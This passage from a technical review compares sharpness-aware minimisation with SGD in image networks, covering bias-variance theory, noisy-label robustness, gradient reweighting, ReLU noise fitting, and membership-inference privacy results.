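Behdin and Mazumder compared SGD and SAM on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using batches of 256, momentum and weight decay. They expected bias to dominate when labels were clean, so SAM should do best early in training and with a large radius. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 was more accurate with SAM than with SGD in almost every epoch, especially the early ones. Larger radii did well for the first 150 epochs, after which their advantage faded.

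Because a large radius seemed to help early and a small one late, they also tried starting with a radius one step above the best fixed value and reducing it towards the end. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Training | SGD | SAM, best fixed ρ | SAM, decaying ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Full | 95.44 | 96.31 | 96.42 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Stopped early | 82.99 | 81.43 | 86.79 |
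| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Full | 79.50 | 82.01 | 82.02 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Stopped early | 58.87 | 60.20 | 61.92 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Full | 95.45 | 96.20 | 96.14 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Stopped early | 85.98 | 85.07 | 88.60 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Full | 79.37 | 80.01 | 80.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Stopped early | 62.58 | 59.38 | 63.37 |

After full training, decaying the radius made almost no difference. The early results compare SGD after 120 epochs with SAM after only 50, because each SAM epoch takes more computation. SAM with the best fixed radius was behind SGD in three of these four comparisons, so most of its early lead disappears once computation is taken into account. The decaying schedule did better, but its radius did not begin to fall until epoch 150 at the earliest, so its early results show the benefit of a larger radius, not of decay. This agrees with the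 theory, in which a larger ρ reduces bias faster. Behdin and Mazumder conclude that a radius that is too large generally does less harm than one that is too small, but they tried nothing above 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, Park and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapse.

The timing of SAM's benefit is harder to reconcile with the convex model. In that model, each step multiplies the remaining distance by a fixed factor, so with a constant learning rate it doesn't matter whether the SAM steps come first or last. When the learning rate falls during training, as it did here, early SAM steps should have the larger effect. But Zhou and colleagues found that SAM helped image networks most at the end of training.

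Behdin and Mazumder tested noisy labels on two versions of CIFAR-10, in which people had mislabelled about 17% and 40% of the training images. The validation labels were clean. Both algorithms lost accuracy late in training, and they lost more when there was more noise. SAM's advantage was larger than with clean labels.

The convex theory predicts the opposite, because SAM has the higher variance there. Its lead should shrink as noise increases, and GD should eventually overtake it. Behdin and Mazumder's simulations of linear regression followed that pattern. They attribute the network results to the non-convex case, where GD's variance can grow without limit. The account is therefore difficult to test, because it can fit either a growing or a shrinking lead. Determining which case applies would require measuring the negative eigenvalues during training and checking whether ρ|d| exceeds 1.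 Training loss falls when a network memorises its labels, which already counts against the kernel explanation. Accounts that follow individual mislabelled examples explain the same gap without negative curvature.

Behdin and Mazumder found only a small benefit from SAM, even in a simulation designed for the theory. They ran kernel regression with an indefinite kernel and recorded each algorithm's best error on new data. SAM's best error was slightly lower than GD's, except when the noise was very high, when it was no lower. GD became much worse than SAM only if training continued long after GD's best point.

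### One example at a time

The main theorems concern full-batch SAM, but in an appendix Behdin and Mazumder analyse linear regression in which each step uses one fresh example. The inputs are vectors x of p independent standard normal numbers, and the starting weights are zero. They calculate the average weights over many possible runs and the error of those average weights on new inputs. The distance from the true weights shrinks at each step by the factor

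1 − η − ηρ(p + 2)

With full batches and the same average curvature, the last term would be only ηρ. The factor p + 2 appears because single-example SAM computes both gradients on the same example, so that example's Hessian xxᵀ enters squared. The average of (xxᵀ)² is p + 2 times the identity matrix. With p = 100, η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, single-example SAM moves the average weights about six times as far per step as SGD, whereas full-batch SAM moves them only 5% farther than GD.

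The effect again comes from training speed. In linear regression, moving uphill along a single training example's gradient multiplies that example's prediction error by 1 + ρ‖x‖². Unnormalised SAM is therefore exactly SGD with a learning rate of η(1 + ρ‖x‖²), which averages about six times η in the worked example.

The calculation also omits variance, which a larger learning rate normally increases. It averages the weights before computing the error, so the random differences between runs cancel and only the bias remains. Behdin and Mazumder's simulation does include variance, and SAM still beat SGD at every noise level they tried. But the runs lasted a single pass through 200 examples, which favours the faster algorithm.

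The appendix does correctly predict what happens when different examples supply the two gradients. The factor p + 2 then drops to 1, so most of SAM's extra effect should disappear. Behdin and Mazumder tested this by splitting each batch in two and using one half for the uphill step and the other for the downhill gradient. Even with batches of 512 and 400 epochs, the best accuracies for a ResNet-50 were 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and 79.55% on CIFAR-100. These are almost the same as SGD's 95.44% and 79.50% with batches of 256 and 200 epochs, and well below ordinary SAM's 96.31% and 82.01%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found much the same.

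### Assumptions and later analyses

Fixing which ReLU units are active makes the analysis tractable, and Behdin and Mazumder justify it for small learning rates or for training close to a minimum. But it removes most of the behaviour that other accounts of SAM rely on, because the network cannot learn new features, drift between minima of different curvature or switch units off. The analysis also leaves out normalisation. On a quadratic loss, normalised SAM ends up in the two-point cycle that Bartlett and colleagues described, so the remaining distance from the minimum does not shrink to zero, although the formulas above imply that it does.

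Later work does not appear to have extended the bias-variance calculation beyond these limits. The closest analysis, *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026), drops several of the assumptions. Sun and Lin study normalised SAM, full-batch or with one example at a time, in a classifier with one wide hidden layer of smooth units, where only that layer's weights are trained. They bound the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss by analysing how much the trained weights depend on any single training example, rather than by splitting the error into bias and variance.

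For full-batch SAM, the expected gap after T steps is at most of order

g²/n + 1/T

where g is the distance the weights must travel from their starting point to bring the training loss down to 1/T. If the classes are well separated, g grows only logarithmically with T. With T proportional to n, the gap then shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM, this bound does not grow with the number of weights.

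However, the theorem requires ρ to be no larger than 1/(ηT²). With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, that is 0.0000001, or 500,000 times smaller than a typical radius of 0.05. At such a small radius, SAM takes almost the same steps as GD. The bound guarantees that SAM then generalises well in a wide network, but gives no reason to expect it to do better than GD.

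## Label noise and rare examples as tests of the accounts

On ordinary images, SAM often improves accuracy by only a percentage point or two, which is consistent with almost any explanation. When some of the training labels are wrong, the improvement can grow to tens of points, and the accounts lead to different predictions about it.

| Account | Effect of wrong labels on SAM's advantage | When the advantage should appear |
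|---|---|---|
| Flatness | It grows, because fitting wrong labels leads to sharp minima, which SAM avoids | In the finished network, along with lower sharpness |
| Features | It grows if SAM favours patterns that many examples share | While the network is learning, possibly long before it reaches a minimum |
| Bias and variance, convex model | It shrinks, because SAM learns the noise faster | Early in training |
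| Bias and variance, negative curvature | It grows, because GD's variance has no limit | Late in training |

### The original noisy-label results

Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of the training labels in CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and tested it on correctly labelled images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. MentorMix is a more complex method designed to handle wrong labels, and its figures come from earlier work.

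| Share of labels changed | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 81.0 |

Although SAM was not designed to handle wrong labels, it did better than every specialised method in the comparison except MentorMix. Its lead over SGD grew from about 10 points to 52 as the noise increased. This result conflicts with the convex bias-variance model, as do Behdin and Mazumder's own noisy-label experiments.

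SGD's accuracy is only slightly higher than the share of unchanged labels, as one would expect from a network that has memorised its training set. Part of SAM's lead may therefore come from SGD getting worse late in training, which early stopping would have prevented.

The result also depends heavily on the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues tested different radii in a version of SAM that trains one network, then trains a second on the labels the first predicts. With 60% of labels changed, the validation error was 47.1% at ρ = 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1 and 23.3% at 0.2. With 80% of labels changed, it was 21.0% at ρ = 0.05 and 56.1% at 0.1. They chose ρ using correctly labelled validation images, which someone with a noisy data set may not have.

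SAM can also lose its advantage when label noise is too high. Huang and colleagues and *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) both report that SAM did worse than SGD on CIFAR-100 with 80% wrong labels. The two results may not be independent, since both papers list the same figure, 28.91%, for SGD on CIFAR-10 at that noise level. The 2025 paper suggests that SAM has trouble converging when so many labels are wrong.

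### Accuracy before the wrong labels take over

When some CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong, test accuracy peaks partway through training, then falls as the network begins to fit them. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, argue that a good explanation must account for the height of this peak, which comes long before the loss converges. They gave each example its own uphill step in SAM (m = 1). With 30% wrong labels, a ResNet-18 reached a best test accuracy of 69.5% with SAM and 52.5% with SGD.

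The SAM network fitted more of the correct labels before it started to fit the wrong ones. In the early epochs, test accuracy closely followed the gap between training accuracy on correctly labelled examples and on mislabelled ones.

To find the cause, Baek and colleagues split the gradient into two factors. For an example with label t (1 or −1) and model output f, the downhill direction under logistic loss is

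−∇ℓ = t · σ(−tf) · ∇f

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The factor σ(−tf) is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite class, so it is large when the model disagrees with the label. The other factor, ∇f, is the network's Jacobian, the derivative of its output with respect to the weights.

In a linear model, the Jacobian is the input x, so SAM can change only the factor σ(−tf). The uphill step lowers tf by ρ‖x‖. The table shows the effect when ρ‖x‖ is 1.

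| Example | tf | Factor without SAM | Factor with SAM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, already fitted | 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.5 times |
| Wrong label, not fitted | −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 times |

Baek and colleagues prove that, among inputs of equal length, the increase is larger for examples with lower loss. Under GD, correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first because they are the majority, so their loss falls sooner. Their contribution then shrinks, and mislabelled examples come to dominate. SAM delays this shift by keeping the contribution of the fitted examples larger.

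One test used artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions, only one of which carried information about the true label. With 40% wrong labels, the best test accuracy rose steadily as ρ increased from 0 to 0.18. In the limit of very large ρ, every example counts equally, and training moves the weights along the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. With enough data, this average points towards the best possible classifier.

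Flatness does not easily explain these linear experiments. SAM helped even when there were more examples than weights. With enough noisy examples, a linear model has only one minimum, so SAM cannot be choosing a flatter one. Full-batch SAM brought little benefit unless ρ was extremely large. It then finished with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy. However, this argument concerns only the sharpness of the final solution. In deep networks, SAM can also limit curvature early in training, and experiments on linear models cannot rule out a benefit from that.

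The bias-variance model of linear regression does not capture the reweighting because it uses squared error and unnormalised SAM. Together, these scale up the errors on inputs of equal norm by the same factor.

### The Jacobian in deep networks

Springer and colleagues found a similar reweighting in networks that learn their own features. Baek and colleagues also observed it in a ResNet-18, but found that it contributed little to the improvement. They tested each factor separately by computing one at the ascent point and the other at the current weights. The table gives the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels.

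| Training | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM's change to the factor σ(−tf) only | 54.13% |
| SAM's change to the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| SAM with m = 1 | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

Changing only the Jacobian kept 98% of SAM's gain. The same pattern appeared in two-layer networks, with and without ReLU units. This contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier suggestion that the reweighting explains SAM's resistance to wrong labels in deep networks. However, all the versions used ρ = 0.01, the best radius for ordinary SAM, and the reweighting might have helped more with its own, larger radius.

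Functional-SAM, which did better than ordinary SAM on language models, also keeps only the change to the Jacobian, which describes how the outputs depend on the weights. In both cases, this change is the useful part of the update.

Baek and colleagues work out what this part does in a two-layer linear network with output f = v · Wx. Let z = Wx be the hidden activations and J the length of ∇f. The downhill directions for one example become

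- for W: σ(−tf) (tv − (ρ/J)z) xᵀ
- for v: σ(−tf) (tz − (ρ‖x‖²/J)v)

Without SAM, only the terms tv and tz would appear in the brackets. The extra term for W shrinks the hidden activations, and the extra term for v shrinks the output weights. In a ResNet-18, SAM also substantially shrank the last layer's weights and the activations that feed into it.

Smaller activations and weights limit the size of the output, which indirectly changes the balance between examples. If tf is C for a fitted example and −C for a mislabelled one, the fitted example's factor is e^(−C) times the mislabelled one's. The fitted example therefore counts 5% as much as the mislabelled one at C = 3, and 37% as much at C = 1. Baek and colleagues suggest that SAM keeps correctly labelled examples influential in this way.

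To test the idea, they trained with SGD and added a penalty on the last layer's weights and input activations. As the table shows, this closed about half the gap between SGD and SAM when some labels were wrong. With correct labels, the same penalty gained only about 1 point, while SAM gained 8. The mechanism therefore explains a good part of SAM's resistance to wrong labels, but little of its advantage on clean data.

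The set-up also differs from the one in which SAM's gains are best documented. Giving every example its own uphill step made training unstable with batch normalisation, so the experiments used layer normalisation instead. They also used no data augmentation and a constant learning rate, and their accuracies are far below those that Foret and colleagues reported at similar noise levels.

### When SGD fits noise and SAM learns the signal

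Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, prove a related result for ReLU networks. Each artificial image has P patches of d numbers each. One randomly placed patch contains a fixed signal vector μ, multiplied by the true label (1 or −1). The other patches contain a random noise vector ξ, whose entries have standard deviation s. The observed label is wrong with probability p.

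The model is a two-layer convolutional network. It applies each filter, which has d weights, to every patch, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. Half of the filters count towards each class, and training changes only the filters.

A filter can learn the signal, which helps on new images, or the noise vectors of particular training images, which does not. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the filters can store each image's noise with little interference. SGD learns both the signal and the noise. Chen and colleagues show that, with n training images, the outcome depends on the ratio

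n‖μ‖⁴ / (dP⁴s⁴)

If the ratio is above some constant, SGD's test error is close to p, the lowest possible when a fraction p of test labels are wrong. If the ratio is below another constant, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The training loss is almost zero in both cases. For SGD to reach the lower test error, the signal must therefore grow with the fourth root of the dimension, so if each patch has 16 times as many numbers, the signal must be twice as strong. With SAM, the required strength hardly depends on the dimension.

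The difference comes from the ReLU. Suppose a filter for the image's labelled class responds positively to that image's noise. SGD would strengthen this response. SAM's uphill step first moves the filter against the noise vector, far enough to make the response negative. The ReLU outputs zero at the ascent point, so the gradient from the noise patches is zero and the filter does not learn them. In this model the noise vectors are much longer than the signal, so the uphill step changes the response to noise far more than the response to the signal.

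Whether a ReLU is on or off affects the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, so this mechanism also works through the Jacobian. It may help explain why a small change in radius made such a large difference in Foret and colleagues' results, since the uphill step has to be long enough to switch the units off. But a stability limit that SAM crosses at a certain radius could produce the same pattern.

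The proof does not use the Hessian, because a tiny change in the weights can switch a ReLU on or off and abruptly change the gradient. The result also contradicts the convex bias-variance model, in which SAM learns noise faster.

The theorem requires very small starting weights, a radius matched to the size of the noise, and a low rate of wrong labels, so it does not cover the image experiments, where 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong. It also describes training with SAM first and SGD afterwards. Zhou and colleagues tried this order on ordinary image data and found that early SAM made little difference.

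Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and varied when SAM started. With a radius of 0.02, accuracy was 77.1% when SAM started after 10% of training and 76.6% when it started after 90%, compared with 76.4% without SAM. An earlier start also means more training with SAM, so this experiment does not show that SAM matters most early in training.

Their other experiments support the theory but don't test its predictions about wrong labels. On artificial data with 20 training images and no wrong labels, SAM succeeded over a much wider range of dimensions and signal strengths than GD. Larger learning rates helped GD, but not enough to match SAM. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, SAM's lead over SGD grew from 0.5 points to at most 1.0, which is much smaller than its lead when labels are wrong.

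### Rare examples and membership privacy

If SAM learned less about individual training examples, it should be harder to tell which examples a network had trained on. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied saddle points, found that it was easier with SAM. They used membership inference attacks, which try to determine from a network's outputs whether a given example was in its training set. The simplest kind guesses that it was if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The table gives results in per cent, and random guessing would achieve 50% attack accuracy.

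| Data set | Test accuracy, SGD / SAM | Attack accuracy, SGD / SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.00 / 96.72 | 59.37 / 61.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.30 / 81.60 | 77.19 / 79.10 |
| Purchase-100 | 85.50 / 85.54 | 66.76 / 67.30 |
| Texas-100 (medical) | 50.83 / 51.34 | 65.20 / 66.59 |
| EyePacs (medical) | 73.67 / 75.41 | 73.40 / 77.07 |

On every data set, networks trained with SAM were more accurate than those trained with SGD, and their training examples were easier to identify. The differences were small, but a stronger attack gave similar results. The stronger attack trains many other networks on random halves of the data to learn how a network's output on each example depends on whether it trained on that example. With the false-positive rate limited to 0.1%, this attack identified 12.5% of the CIFAR-10 training examples with SAM and 8.8% with SGD.

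Kim and colleagues also designed an optimiser that seeks sharp minima. On CIFAR-100 it lowered attack accuracy to 59.69%, but it also lowered test accuracy to 76.14%. The optimiser subtracts a multiple of the highest nearby loss from the training loss, which both favours sharp minima and weakens the incentive to fit the data. Either effect could make an attack harder, so the result doesn't establish that flatness itself reveals training examples.

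SAM's vulnerability appears to come partly from its lower confidence on new examples. SGD more often made extremely confident predictions on unseen data, both right and wrong, and the attacker mistakes these examples for training data. Suppose the outputs have size 3 on every training example, and the attacker labels an example as training data when its output exceeds 2.5 in size. If outputs on new examples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2, about 21% of them cross the threshold, compared with about 10% if the standard deviation is 1.5.

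Kim and colleagues prove that a similar narrowing occurs in linear models that fit every label exactly. They represent SGD by the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and SAM by the solution with an extra penalty on directions in which the inputs vary most. However, SAM would not reach the second solution in a linear model. If the weights start at zero, SAM and GD both reach the first solution, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs. The theorem therefore shows how a narrower spread helps an attacker, but not that SAM narrows the spread.

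This argument concerns the spread across new inputs for a single trained network, while Behdin and Mazumder's model concerns the variance across training runs with different label noise. SAM could therefore lower one while raising the other.

### Which examples SAM memorises

Kim and colleagues argue that SAM also depends more on unusual training examples than SGD does. They measure this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. On CIFAR-100, fewer examples had scores near zero with SAM than with SGD, and more had intermediate scores. In the tiger class, the images that SAM memorised more included tigers in water and close-ups of heads.

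The test images were divided into five groups by how many training images influenced the prediction. SAM's improvement over SGD came mostly from unusual images, such as one of a white tiger, whose classification depended on a few similar training images. On the most typical images, SGD was very slightly better.

The memorisation scores are weaker evidence than the attacks. Kim and colleagues computed SAM's scores themselves but took SGD's from an earlier public release, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison. The average score over the training set equals training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out examples, so if both methods fit all their training data, the one that generalises better must have the lower average. SAM's higher scores therefore suggest that the SGD networks fitted their training data less completely, or that the SAM networks in this comparison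 did not generalise better.

Even if the scores are right, they are compatible with the finding that SAM is slower to fit wrong labels. Baek and colleagues compare the two groups of training examples before the network fits the wrong labels. In the theorem by Chen and colleagues, SAM learns less noise at first, but the finished network still fits the wrong labels. Kim and colleagues measure how much the finished network depends on each example. A network can be slow to fit wrong labels and still rely heavily on a few correctly labelled white tigers that help it recognise other white tigers.

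The results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the flatness account, in which flatter networks generalise better because they memorise less. Learning unusual patterns fits better with Springer and colleagues' finding that SAM strengthens features SGD neglects. Early reliance on weak features in diagonal networks is also consistent with that finding.

But the feature account does not easily explain why SAM would both resist wrong labels and learn rare examples better. Rare and mislabelled examples look much alike early in training, because both have high loss and few similar examples support their labels. The reweighting in linear models reduces the relative influence of both, so it cannot explain the two effects together. Limiting the size of the outputs might produce both effects by keeping common features from dominating, but none of these experiments tested that. One could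 test it by adding wrong labels to a data set with known rare groups and tracking how quickly SAM and SGD fit each kind of example.
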